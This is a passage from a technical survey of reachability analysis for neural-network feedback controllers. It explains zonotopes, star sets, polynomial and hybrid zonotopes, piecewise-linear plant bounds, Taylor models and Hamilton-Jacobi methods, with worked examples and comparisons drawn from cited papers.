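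For goals, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes an outer box, then looks for the largest part of it whose forward over-approximation stays within the target. This containment guarantees that every state in that part reaches the target, so the search can use any heuristic.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give up certainty to make the computation scale, because computing provable preimage bounds is #P-hard (at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula). Their method trains an ensemble of randomized decision trees to propose regions of inputs that satisfy the desired property, then draws more samples to refine them. It guarantees, with high confidence, that nearly all of a proposed region has the property and that the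 regions together cover most of the preimage. For obstacle avoidance, this is weaker than a sound over-approximation, because the small part of the preimage that the regions miss may contain a starting state that leads to a collision.

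## Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope is a polytope that needs no list of facets, because a center c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p, called generators, describe it completely:

Z = {c + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p : every βᵢ lies between −1 and 1}.

A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis.

### Exact maps and sums

Multiplying every point of Z by a matrix M gives the zonotope with center Mc and generators Mg₁, …, Mg_p. Adding every point of one zonotope to every point of another gives a zonotope whose center is the sum of the two centers and whose generators are those of both. Both operations are exact and need no solver. The limits of Z in a direction d also have a closed form because the coefficients vary independently, and the largest value of d·x is d·c + Σᵢ|d·gᵢ|.

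Suppose the double integrator starts in the square where position and velocity both range from 0 to 1, and its acceleration can take any value from −1 to 1. The square has center (0.5, 0.5) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The matrix A moves the center to (1, 0.5) and the generators to (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the acceleration adds B = (0.5, 1) as a third generator. The result is the exact reachable set, a hexagon of area 4, while the smallest box around it has area 9. After five steps, the exact set has only seven generators.

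The saving over a list of facets is larger in higher dimensions. With six state variables, a zonotope with 20 generators can have 31,008 facets, but 126 numbers describe it.

A zonotope is symmetric about its center, and the intersection of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope. Backward analysis depends on intersections because it keeps only the states whose successors lie in the target, so plain zonotopes suit forward analysis better.

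### What happens at a ReLU

The closed form gives the limits l and h of each neuron's input. If the neuron is stable, the ReLU acts as a linear map and the zonotope stays exact. If l < 0 < h, the analysis encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

λy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ λ(y − l), where λ = h/(h − l).

The upper line is the chord from before, and the lower line has the same slope, as in Fast-Lin. The vertical distance between them is h|l|/(h + |l|) everywhere. Each undecided neuron therefore adds one generator, half as long as this distance, to cover the band between the lines.

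In the one-neuron example on [−1, 2], the state is x = 0.5 + 1.5β₁. The slope and the distance are both 2/3, so the ReLU's output is (2/3)x + 1/3 + (1/3)β₂. Subtracting half of this from x gives the next state,

1/6 + β₁ − (1/6)β₂,

which lies in [−1, 4/3]. Separate analysis gave [−2, 2], and the true range is [−1, 1]. The zonotope does better than separate analysis because β₁ appears in both the state and the control, so their contributions partly cancel. CROWN's area rule gives the exact range here because its lower line can have a different slope from the chord. A single new generator can't describe such a wedge, because it always adds a band of constant width.

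The new generators also carry over to later steps. If all ten hidden neurons of the double integrator's controller stay undecided, the set has 502 generators after 50 steps, and every linear map multiplies all of them.

### Order reduction

To limit this growth, an analysis repeatedly replaces the zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. It usually sets a maximum order, which is the number of generators divided by the number of state variables. In *RAZeR*, Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026) sort the common reduction methods into boxing and absorption. Boxing keeps some generators and encloses the rest in a box. The box's half-width in each variable is the sum of the absolute values of the enclosed generators' entries for that variable. Absorption chooses one basis generator per state variable, writes each surplus generator as a combination of the basis, and stretches the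 basis generators enough to cover it.

The hexagon above has the generators (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and its area is 4. Boxing reduces the generators to two and gives the box of area 9, more than twice the true area. Absorption gives a tighter result because the middle generator is half the sum of the other two. It stretches those two by a factor of 1.5, and the resulting parallelogram has area 4.5, which is 12.5% too large.

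Boxing at every step brings back the wrapping effect. Absorption works best when the basis generators are perpendicular, and its error grows as the dynamics shear them. Boxing removes the shear, so alternating between the two methods can be better than using either one throughout.

RAZeR makes this choice separately for each surplus generator. It estimates how wide the set would be after the next linear map under each method and picks the smaller width. A bad estimate can make the set looser but not unsound. Krsmanović and colleagues tested it on eleven scenarios with nonlinear dynamics, at orders from 3 to 20. In almost all of them, its final set was tighter than the one from the best of four fixed methods, and it took 10% longer on average. It did worse on two groups of benchmarks, probably because it predicted the next map poorly. These tests used nonlinear plants, so they don't show how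 much RAZeR would gain with a neural controller.

If avoiding an obstacle means satisfying Hx ≤ b, an engineer can also use H in place of the next map, so that RAZeR keeps the error small in the directions that the safety check measures.

### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope also requires the coefficients to satisfy linear equations, Eβ = e. For instance, let x₁ = β₁ and x₂ = β₂, and add a third coefficient that affects neither variable but satisfies

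β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = −1.

Since β₃ lies between −1 and 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ can't exceed 0. This cuts the square along its diagonal and leaves a triangle, which no plain zonotope can represent because a triangle has no center of symmetry. Every bounded convex polytope can be described this way.

Linear maps, sums and intersections are all exact. An intersection only adds equations that require both descriptions to give the same point. Finding a limit takes more computation because the coefficients no longer vary independently, so each limit requires solving a linear program. Checking whether the set is empty also requires solving one.

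With the extra equations, the analysis can relax a ReLU to the triangle formed by the chord and the two pieces of the ReLU, which is tighter than the band between two parallel lines. The construction in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* adds five coefficients and three equations for each undecided neuron, while a plain zonotope adds one coefficient.

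### Star sets

Star sets, which the verification tool NNV uses, describe the same convex polytopes with inequalities:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_p v_p, with Cα ≤ d.

A linear map again changes only c and the vectors vᵢ, and a new linear condition on the state adds a row to C. As with constrained zonotopes, finding the set's limits requires solving linear programs.

Stars can also pass through a ReLU exactly. If a neuron is undecided, the analysis splits the star into one part with y ≥ 0, where the neuron outputs y, and another with y ≤ 0, where it outputs 0. In the one-neuron example, [−1, 2] splits into [0, 2] and [−1, 0], whose successors [0, 1] and [−1, 0] together form the exact set.

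Each split can double the number of stars, so their number can grow as fast as the number of activation patterns. The stars are independent, so several processors can work on them at once, but this doesn't prevent the exponential growth. The alternative is to keep one star and relax each undecided neuron to its triangle, which adds one variable and three inequalities for each such neuron.

### Polynomial zonotopes

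Zonotopes and star sets have flat faces, so they fit curved sets only approximately. A polynomial zonotope can be curved because it multiplies some of its generators by powers and products of the coefficients. For example, the points (β, β²) with β between −1 and 1 form a piece of a parabola, which no finite union of polytopes can represent exactly.

Polynomial zonotopes represent every polynomial image of a box exactly, so sums, products and polynomial plants introduce no error. In 2021, Kochdumper and Althoff published a sparse version that stores only the nonzero terms, and the MATLAB toolbox CORA uses it.

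Finding limits again takes the most computation, and it now requires maximizing a polynomial. Bounding each term separately is fast but loose. For β − β², this gives [−2, 1], although the true range is [−2, 0.25]. Splitting the range of β tightens the limits but increases the number of cases.

Smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid are not polynomials, so the analysis has to replace each with a polynomial q and add a remainder r that covers the largest difference between the function and q. Existing tools generally use a Taylor polynomial, which matches the function and its derivatives at the center of the neuron's input range.

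Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that a Taylor polynomial can be very inaccurate over a wide range. The sigmoid is smooth for real inputs but becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±πi. Its Taylor polynomials centered at 0 therefore converge only for inputs within π of 0, and farther out a higher degree makes them less accurate. On [−4, 4], the degree-10 Taylor polynomial is off by up to 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. Steeper sigmoids have a smaller radius of convergence.

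Xie and Alanwar instead use a polynomial that matches the function at Chebyshev points, which span the range and are closer together near its ends. At degree 10, the largest error on [−4, 4] is 0.00044.

### Bounding the Chebyshev remainder

The method computes several bounds on the remainder and uses the smallest, which is sound because each of them is. For a function g on [m − w, m + w] and a polynomial of degree N, one bound is

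r = w^(N+1) · max|g^(N+1)| / ((N+1)! · 2^N),

where g^(N+1) is the (N+1)-th derivative. The corresponding Taylor bound lacks the factor 2^N, so it is 16 times as large at degree 4.

A bound that is better suited to wide ranges uses an ellipse around the range in the complex plane. If g has no singularity inside the ellipse and its absolute value there is at most M, then

r = 4M / ((ρ − 1)ρ^N),

where ρ > 1 grows with the size of the ellipse relative to the range. A thin enough ellipse avoids every singularity off the real range, so the bound exists for any width, although a wide range may need a high degree. As a fallback, the maximum of |g| plus the absolute values of the polynomial's Chebyshev coefficients is also a valid remainder.

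### What the Chebyshev method gains

To isolate the effect of the polynomial, Xie and Alanwar compared Chebyshev and Taylor versions of the same program. On TORA, the cart with an actuator, both versions proved the published specification from the published initial set, and the sets they computed agreed to eight significant digits. The results differed only when Xie and Alanwar enlarged the initial set. With a sigmoid controller, the degree-4 Taylor version completed the analysis for initial sets up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 times for Taylor and 181 times for Chebyshev. On an adaptive cruise controller, the provable initial set was only 5% wider with Chebyshev.

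These gains are much smaller than the factor of 16 in the remainder bound. After each step, the program stores the accumulated remainders as a box, so wrapping error builds up no matter how good the polynomial is. Improving the Taylor version also shrank the gain, reducing the ratio between the provable widths from 1.33–1.38 to 1.09–1.22 on an earlier set of closed-loop tests.

Splitting the initial set can also make the Taylor version work. On an oscillator with rational damping, the Taylor version failed on some initial sets when they were left whole but succeeded when they were split into two to four pieces. This took 1.4 to 3 times as many runs as the Chebyshev version needed, so a better polynomial can replace a modest amount of splitting.

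The comparison includes one outside tool, TMJets, a Taylor-based program from the JuliaReach toolbox. On a pendulum at larger amplitudes, the paper's Taylor version handled initial sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as TMJets did, and replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials allowed sets another 7% to 16% larger. However, TMJets gives a stronger guarantee, because its sets cover the pendulum's continuous motion and not only a discretized model.

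The Chebyshev method doesn't help with ReLU controllers, because a polynomial can't reproduce the kink in a ReLU. On single ReLU layers, the method certified only 85% to 89% of what the Taylor version did, and on a closed loop with a ReLU controller the two tied.

### Hybrid zonotopes and the graph of a ReLU

A hybrid zonotope is a constrained zonotope in which some coefficients may take only the values −1 and 1. Each choice of these binary coefficients gives a constrained zonotope, so a set with b binary generators is a union of up to 2ᵇ polytopes. The set can have holes or separate pieces, yet a few matrices describe it. But finding how far the set extends in a given direction, or checking whether it is empty, requires solving a mixed-integer linear program.

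*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) uses hybrid zonotopes for exact forward analysis. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) computes exact backprojection sets.

Their construction starts with the graph of a single ReLU, meaning all the pairs of an input y and its output z. The graph consists of two line segments, and one binary coefficient δ selects between them. On [−1, 2], the formulas are

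y = 1 − 0.5β₁ − β₂ − 0.5δ,
z = 1 − β₂,

with β₁ + β₃ + δ = 1 and β₂ + β₄ − δ = 1.

If δ = 1, the last equation forces β₂ = 1, so z = 0 and y ranges from −1 to 0. If δ = −1, the first equation forces β₁ = 1, so z = y and both range from 0 to 2. These two segments are the inactive and active pieces of the ReLU. Letting δ take any value between −1 and 1 fills in the triangle between them and turns the set back into a constrained zonotope.

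For a whole network, the algorithm repeats this layer by layer. It applies the weights to the current set as a linear map, then intersects the result with one copy of the ReLU graph per neuron. The final hybrid zonotope contains exactly the pairs (x, π(x)) for all states x in the operating region. Each hidden neuron adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations, whereas the description in the earlier construction by Zhang and Xu grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

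### Backprojection by intersection and projection

The backprojection set follows from the network's graph in two operations:

1. Intersect. Keep only the pairs (x, u) for which Ax + Bu + c lies in the target. In the description, this adds equations that set the next state equal to a point of the target.
2. Project. Drop the control u and keep x, which means deleting the rows of the center and generators that belong to u.

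Neither operation requires a solver or a relaxation. In the one-neuron example, the target [0.5, 1] can be written as 0.75 + 0.25τ, where τ lies between −1 and 1. When the neuron is active, the next state is 0.5x, so the new equation gives x = 1.5 + 0.5τ, which is the interval [1, 2]. When it is inactive, the next state is at most 0, so the equation has no solution. The result is therefore the true backprojection set, which BReach-LP found only with a suitable slope for the lower bound on the ReLU.

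The result is exact if the plant is linear, the activation functions are piecewise linear, and the target and operating region are hybrid zonotopes. The interval over which the algorithm constructs each ReLU graph must also contain every input the neuron can receive. This interval can be much wider than necessary without affecting exactness, but tighter intervals help the solver, as in any mixed-integer encoding.

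Using each backprojection set as the next target gives the sets further back in time. If the region and the target are boxes and the network has N hidden neurons, the set T steps back has T·N binary generators. Its description grows linearly, but the number of polytopes it may represent grows as 2^(T·N).

### Times compared with linear programs

Zhang, Zhang and Xu tested the method on the double integrator over five steps. Their controller has hidden layers of ten and five neurons, and two more neurons enforce the acceleration limits. This gives 17 binary generators per step and 85 in the last set, along with 352 continuous generators and 265 equations. They compared it with the one-step BReach-LP and the two-pass ReBReach-LP:

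| Method | Computing five sets (s) | Solver time for the safety check (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotopes | 0.045 | 0.639 | proof |
| BReach-LP | 1.23 | none | false alarm |
| ReBReach-LP | 11.7 | none | false alarm |

The 0.045 seconds cover only assembling the matrices. Checking whether the sets intersect the starting set requires solving five mixed-integer programs, one per step. Each program finds coefficients that describe a common point of the two sets while minimizing the largest absolute value among them. If that value exceeds 1, the sets don't intersect. The linear-programming methods produce boxes, so checking safety only requires comparing their bounds.

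The exact method took 0.68 seconds including the check, a little over half as long as BReach-LP. The programming languages also differ (MATLAB for the hybrid zonotopes, Python for the other two methods), and the Python runtimes probably include much solver overhead. HyBReach-LP solved a similar problem in under a second with less overhead. These times show that exact analysis of a small controller can take about as long as approximate analysis, but they don't establish that hybrid zonotopes are faster.

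Exactness also means that if a check fails because the backprojection set intersects the starting set, at least one starting state leads into the obstacle.

The times were similar for a ground robot with four state variables, at 0.012 seconds for the sets and 0.745 seconds for the check. Its last set has 95 binary generators, a number that depends on the neurons and not on the dimension of the state. The two extra variables would have slowed a grid method much more. But both tests use small networks and only five steps, and the solver's worst-case time doubles with each binary generator. Running the double integrator's controller for 50 steps would produce 850 of them. Unlike stored boxes, the exact sets also require new mixed-integer programs for every new starting set.

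### Limiting the binary generators

A stable neuron needs no binary generator because its graph is a single segment. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* uses CROWN to find the stable neurons first. In a model of two carts joined by springs, the closed loop has 12 hidden neurons, so giving each one a binary generator at each of the four transitions would require 48. The exact forward set at the fifth time point needed only nine.

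The algorithm ranks the remaining neurons across all layers and steps by the area of their triangle, h|l|/2. It keeps those with the largest triangles exact, up to a user-set limit on the number of binary generators, and relaxes the rest. Raising the limit never makes the set larger. In the cart example, a limit of two gave visibly larger sets than the exact ones, but the paper doesn't report runtimes or areas, so the benefit of the compromise is hard to judge.

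The same paper computes the pairs of first and last states once for a whole region. The last states of the pairs that begin in the starting set form the forward set, and the first states of the pairs that end in the target form the backprojection set. Forward analysis usually leaves fewer neurons undecided because it can use the small starting set as the region.

*pyspect* (2025), a toolbox for reachability analysis, mentions two other ways to control the growth: removing redundant generators and organizing the binary choices in a tree. The tree can help because many of the 2ᵇ combinations are empty.

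Curved functions need more binary generators and make the result inexact. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) encloses each curve in a chain of polytopes, with one binary generator per polytope, so a tanh neuron enclosed in four polytopes needs four, compared with one for a ReLU. The paper builds the chain in two ways. One uses a single error margin along the whole curve and needs 12 continuous generators. The other, based on *OVERT*, varies the margin along the curve, which usually fits better but needs 16.

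The same enclosures work for a nonlinear plant. After a first pass over the operating region, the method uses mixed-integer programs to find a box around each backprojection set, encloses the plant's curves again over that smaller box, and repeats the analysis. Each repetition can tighten the set, as in DRIP, but here it does so by refining the bounds on the plant. The description of a ReLU controller is exact throughout.

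*Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) combines binary coefficients with powers and products of continuous coefficients, so a single set can have both separate pieces and curved edges. Ordinary hybrid zonotopes are the special case with no powers or products.

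## Nonlinear and continuous-time dynamics

The linear programs in the forward and backward methods depend on a plant of the form Ax + Bu + c. With such a plant, affine bounds on the control keep every constraint linear, and a solver quickly finds the true extremes of each state variable. Most vehicles have a more complicated plant. If a ground robot's control inputs are its speed v and its heading θ, its position changes by

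p_x(t+1) = p_x(t) + v cos θ,
p_y(t+1) = p_y(t) + v sin θ.

With nonlinear dynamics, the possible combinations of old position, control and new position no longer form a convex set. A general nonlinear solver may then stop at a local maximum, which is unsound as an upper bound because some states can lie beyond it.

Some earlier methods avoided the problem by fitting a simpler model to data from the plant. *OVERT* argues that a proof about the fitted model does not apply to the original plant, because nothing bounds the difference between them. A sound method has to bound the plant's dynamics, as CROWN bounds the network's output.

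### Piecewise-linear bounds on the plant

*OVERT* encloses a nonlinear plant in two stages. The first rewrites each state variable's update as a chain of simple equations. For example, f = sin(x² + y − log z) becomes

a = x², b = log z, c = a + y − b, f = sin c.

The rewriting is exact, and each nonlinear equation now involves a function of only one variable. The algorithm rewrites products using xy = exp(log x + log y), which holds for positive x and y, so it first shifts and scales the variables to make them positive.

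The second stage replaces each nonlinear function with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. Where the function is convex, chords bound it from above and tangents from below. The reverse holds where it is concave. The algorithm chooses breakpoints that minimize the area between the bound and the function. For chords, the area is smallest when the function's slope at each interior breakpoint equals the slope of the line through the two neighbouring points. For tangents, the best point of contact is the midpoint of each piece.

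On the interval [0, 2], a single chord bounds x² from above by 2x, with a gap of up to 1. Two chords that meet at x = 1 reduce the largest gap to 1/4, and n chords reduce it to 1/n². Each additional piece makes the later optimization harder, so the user must trade accuracy against computation time. A product takes especially long to handle because it is rewritten using two logarithms and an exponential, each with its own bounds.

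The algorithm finds the meeting points numerically, but a misplaced point only loosens the bound, because any chord of a convex function lies above the function. The algorithm also moves every bound outward by a small margin to allow for rounding errors.

Because the bounds are piecewise linear, they can be combined with an exact encoding of a ReLU controller in a mixed-integer linear program. Sidrane and colleagues first tried the exact network verifier Reluplex, but the mixed-integer version was faster. Zhang and colleagues use hybrid zonotopes to store similar enclosures in their work on nonlinear plants.

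### Backprojection sets from mixed-integer programs

Rober and colleagues use these bounds in BReach-MILP, the nonlinear counterpart of BReach-LP:

1. Bound the plant over the whole operating region and all admissible controls.
2. Ignoring the network, minimize and maximize each state variable to find a box around the backreachable set.
3. Bound the plant again over this smaller box, and add the exact encoding of the network.
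4. Minimize and maximize each state variable again. The resulting box is the over-approximation of the backprojection set and becomes the target for the next step back, which starts at step 2.

With n state variables, this takes 4n mixed-integer programs per time step, and half of them include the network. The ground robot has two state variables, so nine steps take 72 programs.

An example with one state variable shows why the method bounds the plant twice. Let the plant be x(t+1) = x² + u, with the one-neuron controller u = −0.5·max(0, x). The operating region is [0, 2], controls lie in [−1, 0], and the target set is [0.5, 3]. The true backprojection set is [1, 2].

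Over the operating region, a single chord gives x² ≤ 2x. Some admissible control might then reach the target from any state with 2x ≥ 0.5, so the backreachable box is [0.25, 2]. The chord over this box is lower, 2.25x − 0.5. Subtracting 0.5x for the controller gives an upper bound of 1.75x − 0.5 on the next state, which reaches 0.5 at x = 4/7. The over-approximation is therefore about [0.57, 2]. The original chord would have given [0.33, 2]. Two chords over the smaller box tighten the over-approximation to about [0.89, 2].

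BReach-MILP encodes the controller exactly, so the controller contributes none of the remaining error. Using more linear pieces to bound the plant can reduce the error from those bounds, but not the error from storing the set as a box. The box error accumulates over time unless the method handles several steps together, for example on a hybrid-symbolic schedule.

### A fault in the robot's heading

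Rober and colleagues tested BReach-MILP on the robot with speed and heading as its control inputs. They reused the linear test's vector field, which flows around the obstacle from left to right, and trained the controller on about a million samples of it. None of the nine backprojection boxes touched the starting set, which proves that the robot avoids the obstacle over nine steps.

In the linear test the boxes stayed close to the obstacle, but here they unexpectedly extended farther and farther to its right. This suggested that some states to the right of the obstacle led back into it, although the training field points away from the obstacle there. To check whether this was a false alarm, Rober and colleagues simulated states from the first box and found some that did drive left into the obstacle.

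The cause was that they had represented the heading as an angle between 0 and 2π. To the right of the obstacle, the training data contain headings just above 0 on one side of the horizontal axis and just below 2π on the other. These headings point in nearly the same direction, but their values are far apart. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output must pass through every angle between those values from one side of the axis to the other, including π, which points left.

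The robot in the test starts on the left, so the fault doesn't affect the proof. If the angles had ranged from −π to π, the jump would have been on the left side of the obstacle. Rober and colleagues expect that the boxes would then have extended left into the starting set, and that the system would have been unsafe. A network that outputs the two velocity components, as in the linear test, represents direction without this jump.

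Forward analysis would not have revealed this fault, since it covers only states the robot can reach from the starting set. Rober and colleagues also expect a forward analysis with *OVERT* bounds to raise the same false alarm as in the linear case when trajectories pass on both sides. They give no runtime for BReach-MILP, so the test doesn't show how much longer it takes than the linear method.

### Proving that a nonlinear loop reaches a goal

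Proving that a system reaches a goal requires showing that every successor allowed by the bounds lies in the target. A mixed-integer solver finds *some* combination of variables that satisfies the constraints, so it doesn't check every successor directly. The usual solution is to search for a counterexample, meaning a state in a candidate region with a possible successor outside the target. If the solver proves that none exists, the whole region belongs to the backprojection set.

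*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026) uses mixed-integer programs to under-approximate backward sets of nonlinear loops. The algorithm combines an over-approximation of the plant with ideas from the robustness analysis of vision networks. Such an analysis typically measures how far an image can change before the network might classify it differently. The corresponding measure for a feedback loop is how far one can move from a state that reaches the goal before some possible successor misses it.

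The plant x² + u illustrates this type of search, though not every detail of their algorithm. The state 1.5 moves to 1.5, which is inside the target [0.5, 3]. Over [0.25, 2], a chord and a tangent bound the next state between 1.75x − 1.27 and 1.75x − 0.5. The nearest state to 1.5 for which the bounds allow a successor outside the target is just below 1.01, about 0.49 away. All states closer to 1.5 than that must reach the target, which gives an under-approximation of about [1.01, 1.99] for the true set [1, 2].

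Over-approximating the plant makes this set smaller because it adds successors that the real system doesn't have. Sidrane and Tumova prove that their algorithm is sound and demonstrate it on one numerical example, which is little evidence of how it scales.

Akinwande and colleagues compute inner boxes for the same purpose. Both methods find only part of the true set. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* notes that no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly for these systems.

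### Semidefinite relaxation of polynomial plants

If the plant is polynomial, one can keep CROWN's affine bounds on the network and relax only the plant. Everett and colleagues add a polynomial term g(x) to the linear plant. Bounding the next state in each direction d then requires maximizing Mx + d·g(x) + q instead of Mx + q. This maximization is generally non-convex and can be NP-hard.

The method first reduces the polynomial to products of two variables. For instance, x₁x₂x₃x₄ becomes s₁s₂, with s₁ = x₁x₂ and s₂ = x₃x₄. It then relaxes these products as semidefinite methods relax products of neuron outputs, which gives a semidefinite program whose maximum is a sound upper bound.

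Everett and colleagues tested the method on a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 0.6x₂ − x₁³ + u.

Everett and colleagues discretized the equations in steps of 0.3 seconds and computed six forward sets. The sets contained all the sampled states but were looser than those for linear plants. They give no runtime or error for this test. The method covers only polynomials, so it would need a further approximation to handle the robot's sine and cosine.

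### From time steps to continuous motion

The Duffing oscillator and the pendulum in *OVERT* are continuous-time systems. Both papers use Euler's method to get a discrete-time plant, multiplying the current rate of change by the step length and adding the result to the state. The proof then covers the Euler model and not the original differential equation.

The difference can be large. Consider a point that circles the origin according to

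dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁.

A point circling the origin at 1 radian per second stays at a constant distance from it. In an Euler model with steps of 0.1 seconds, that distance grows by about 0.5% per step, or 37% over a full turn. Even an exact reachability analysis of this model would give the wrong set for the real motion. Smaller steps reduce the error, but the analysis then needs more of them, and each one can loosen the bounds. A discrete-time proof also doesn't cover what happens between steps, when a fast robot might pass through the corner of an obstacle.

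### Interval bounds and the embedding system

Intervals can bound the continuous motion directly. An inclusion function takes a box of inputs and returns a box that contains every output the original function can produce from them. For x² on [1, 2], it might return [1, 4]. CROWN provides an inclusion function for the network because its affine bounds give constant limits over any box.

*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* uses inclusion functions to build an embedding system, whose state consists of the lower and upper limits of the original state variables. A plant with n state variables therefore has an embedding system with 2n. The inclusion function of the closed loop gives the new limits from the old ones in discrete time, and the limits' rates of change in continuous time. There, the upper limit of x₁ must rise at least as fast as x₁ can rise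 anywhere on the face where x₁ equals that limit, because a trajectory can cross the limit only through this face of the box formed by the limits.

A single trajectory of the embedding system, starting from the limits of the initial box, gives a box around the reachable set at every time. The embedding system has only twice as many variables as the original system, so the approach can handle large systems. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan demonstrate it on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

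The tightness of the boxes depends on how the inclusion function combines the plant with the controller. For the earlier plant x² + u, with x in [1, 2] and u = −0.5x, the true range of the next state is [0.5, 3]. If the analysis bounds the two parts separately, x² lies in [1, 4] and u in [−1, −0.5], which gives the looser range [0, 3.5].

The interaction-based method in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* avoids this loss by using the plant's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. In the example, the derivative of x² ranges from 2 to 4 and the controller contributes −0.5, so the derivative of the next state with respect to the current state lies between 1.5 and 3.5. Because this derivative is always positive, the smallest and largest next states occur at the ends of the interval, which gives exactly [0.5, 3].

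With several variables, the interaction-based method adds bounds on the plant's Jacobian to the controller's slopes from CROWN before separating positive from negative effects. The paper's interconnection-based alternative separates them first, so effects that should cancel widen the box instead. For a linear plant, the Jacobian consists of the constant matrices A and B, and the interaction-based bounds preserve the control's dependence on the state, as Reach-LP does.

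This method captures only first-order interactions, so its bounds are still loose for a strongly curved plant over a large box. The wrapping effect also remains. If the circling motion starts in the square where both variables range from −1 to 1, each half-width of the computed box grows at a rate equal to the other half-width. After a quarter turn, each half-width is e^(π/2), or about 4.8, although the true set is the original square again. The discrete analysis with 45° steps gave a half-width of 2 after the same quarter turn because it enclosed the set in a box only twice, while the embedding system does so at every instant.

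### Taylor models over one control period

A Taylor model reduces this error by describing the state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that bounds the approximation error. It therefore preserves how later states depend on the initial state, whereas a box gives only their overall range. Tools based on Taylor models usually assume that a digital controller reads the state at regular times and holds its output constant between readings.

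We can work through one control period by hand for the plant dx/dt = u − x², with a period of 0.1 seconds and initial states x₀ between 1 and 1.2.

1. Pass the Taylor model through the network. The one-neuron controller is active for all these states, so it outputs exactly u = −0.5x₀. In general, the weights act exactly on the polynomials, and each activation function is replaced by a polynomial plus an error interval.
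2. Guess a range that contains the state throughout the period, and check it. For the guess [0.75, 1.2], the rate of change lies between −2.04 and −1.06. The state therefore never rises and falls by at most 0.204, so it stays above 0.79, which confirms the guess.
3. Expand the motion in time. After τ seconds, the state is x₀ − τ(0.5x₀ + x₀²) plus a remainder of τ²/2 times the second derivative. Over the confirmed range, the second derivative lies between 1.59 and 4.90.
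4. Set τ to the length of the period. This gives

x(0.1) = 0.95x₀ − 0.1x₀² + r, with r between 0.0079 and 0.0245.

The next states therefore lie within about [0.858, 1.021]. The true range is about [0.863, 1.018], so the computed range is 5% too wide. Adding the range of the rate of change to the box of initial states would have given about [0.796, 1.094], which is nearly twice as wide as the true range. The polynomial gives a tighter bound because it includes the effect of larger states falling faster.

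The expansion holds for every τ in the period, so the analysis can also check for collisions at times between state readings. In the next period, the controller receives the polynomial from step 4, and its output again depends on x₀.

Repeated substitution raises the degree of the polynomial, so the tool has to move the highest-order terms into the error interval. There is one polynomial for each state variable, and a polynomial of degree 4 has up to 210 terms in six variables and 1,820 in twelve. Higher degrees improve accuracy but make the number of terms grow faster with the number of variables. The error intervals also accumulate from period to period, much like the boxes in a one-step analysis.

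POLAR (Huang et al., 2022) applies this approach to neural feedback loops. A ReLU has no derivative at zero, so POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials there instead of a Taylor expansion. It also carries some error terms through the layers symbolically, which limits the wrapping effect inside the network. Its successor, POLAR-Express, can run on several processor threads in parallel. Methods based on polynomial zonotopes also combine polynomials with error terms, but treat the result as a geometric set.

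### Solving for safety on a grid

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis uses a grid of states instead of following a set. It starts with a function l(x) that is positive outside the obstacle and zero or negative inside, such as the signed distance to the obstacle's edge. V(x, t) is the smallest value of l along the system's trajectory from state x at time t to the final time T, under the worst-case disturbance. If V(x, t) is positive, the system stays clear of the obstacle until T.

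The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube. It contains every state from which the system can enter the obstacle at some time within the horizon, while a backprojection set covers one exact number of steps.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this method to controllers that receive an inaccurate estimate of the state. With the controller fixed, the only unknowns are the disturbance d and the estimation error e. The value function then satisfies

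min{∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where H is the smallest value of ∇V · h(x, d, e), and h is the closed loop's rate of change. A solver starts from V = l at time T and works backward. At each grid point, H gives the worst effect that the disturbance and the error can have on V. The term l(x) − V keeps V from exceeding l, so a state that is already inside the obstacle always counts as unsafe.

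If the controller knew the state exactly, the solver would only have to run the network once at each grid point, with no relaxation. With estimation error, the network may receive any state near the true one, so Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the control over all these possible inputs and then minimize over the bounds. The bounds can make H too small, which enlarges the unsafe set but keeps the analysis conservative.

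In the first test, an aircraft follows the centerline of a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. With a grid of 101 points for each of three state variables, the solver took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor to analyze a 20-second horizon. The analysis verified the aircraft's safety for estimation errors within bounds that covered 99.68% of the errors observed on test images. The result doesn't cover larger errors, including the remaining 0.32%.

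The second test concerns a lunar rover whose position estimate gets worse the longer it drives in the dark. For a conventional version of the controller, Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random trajectories from each grid point. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis found, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

### Tighter sets in few dimensions

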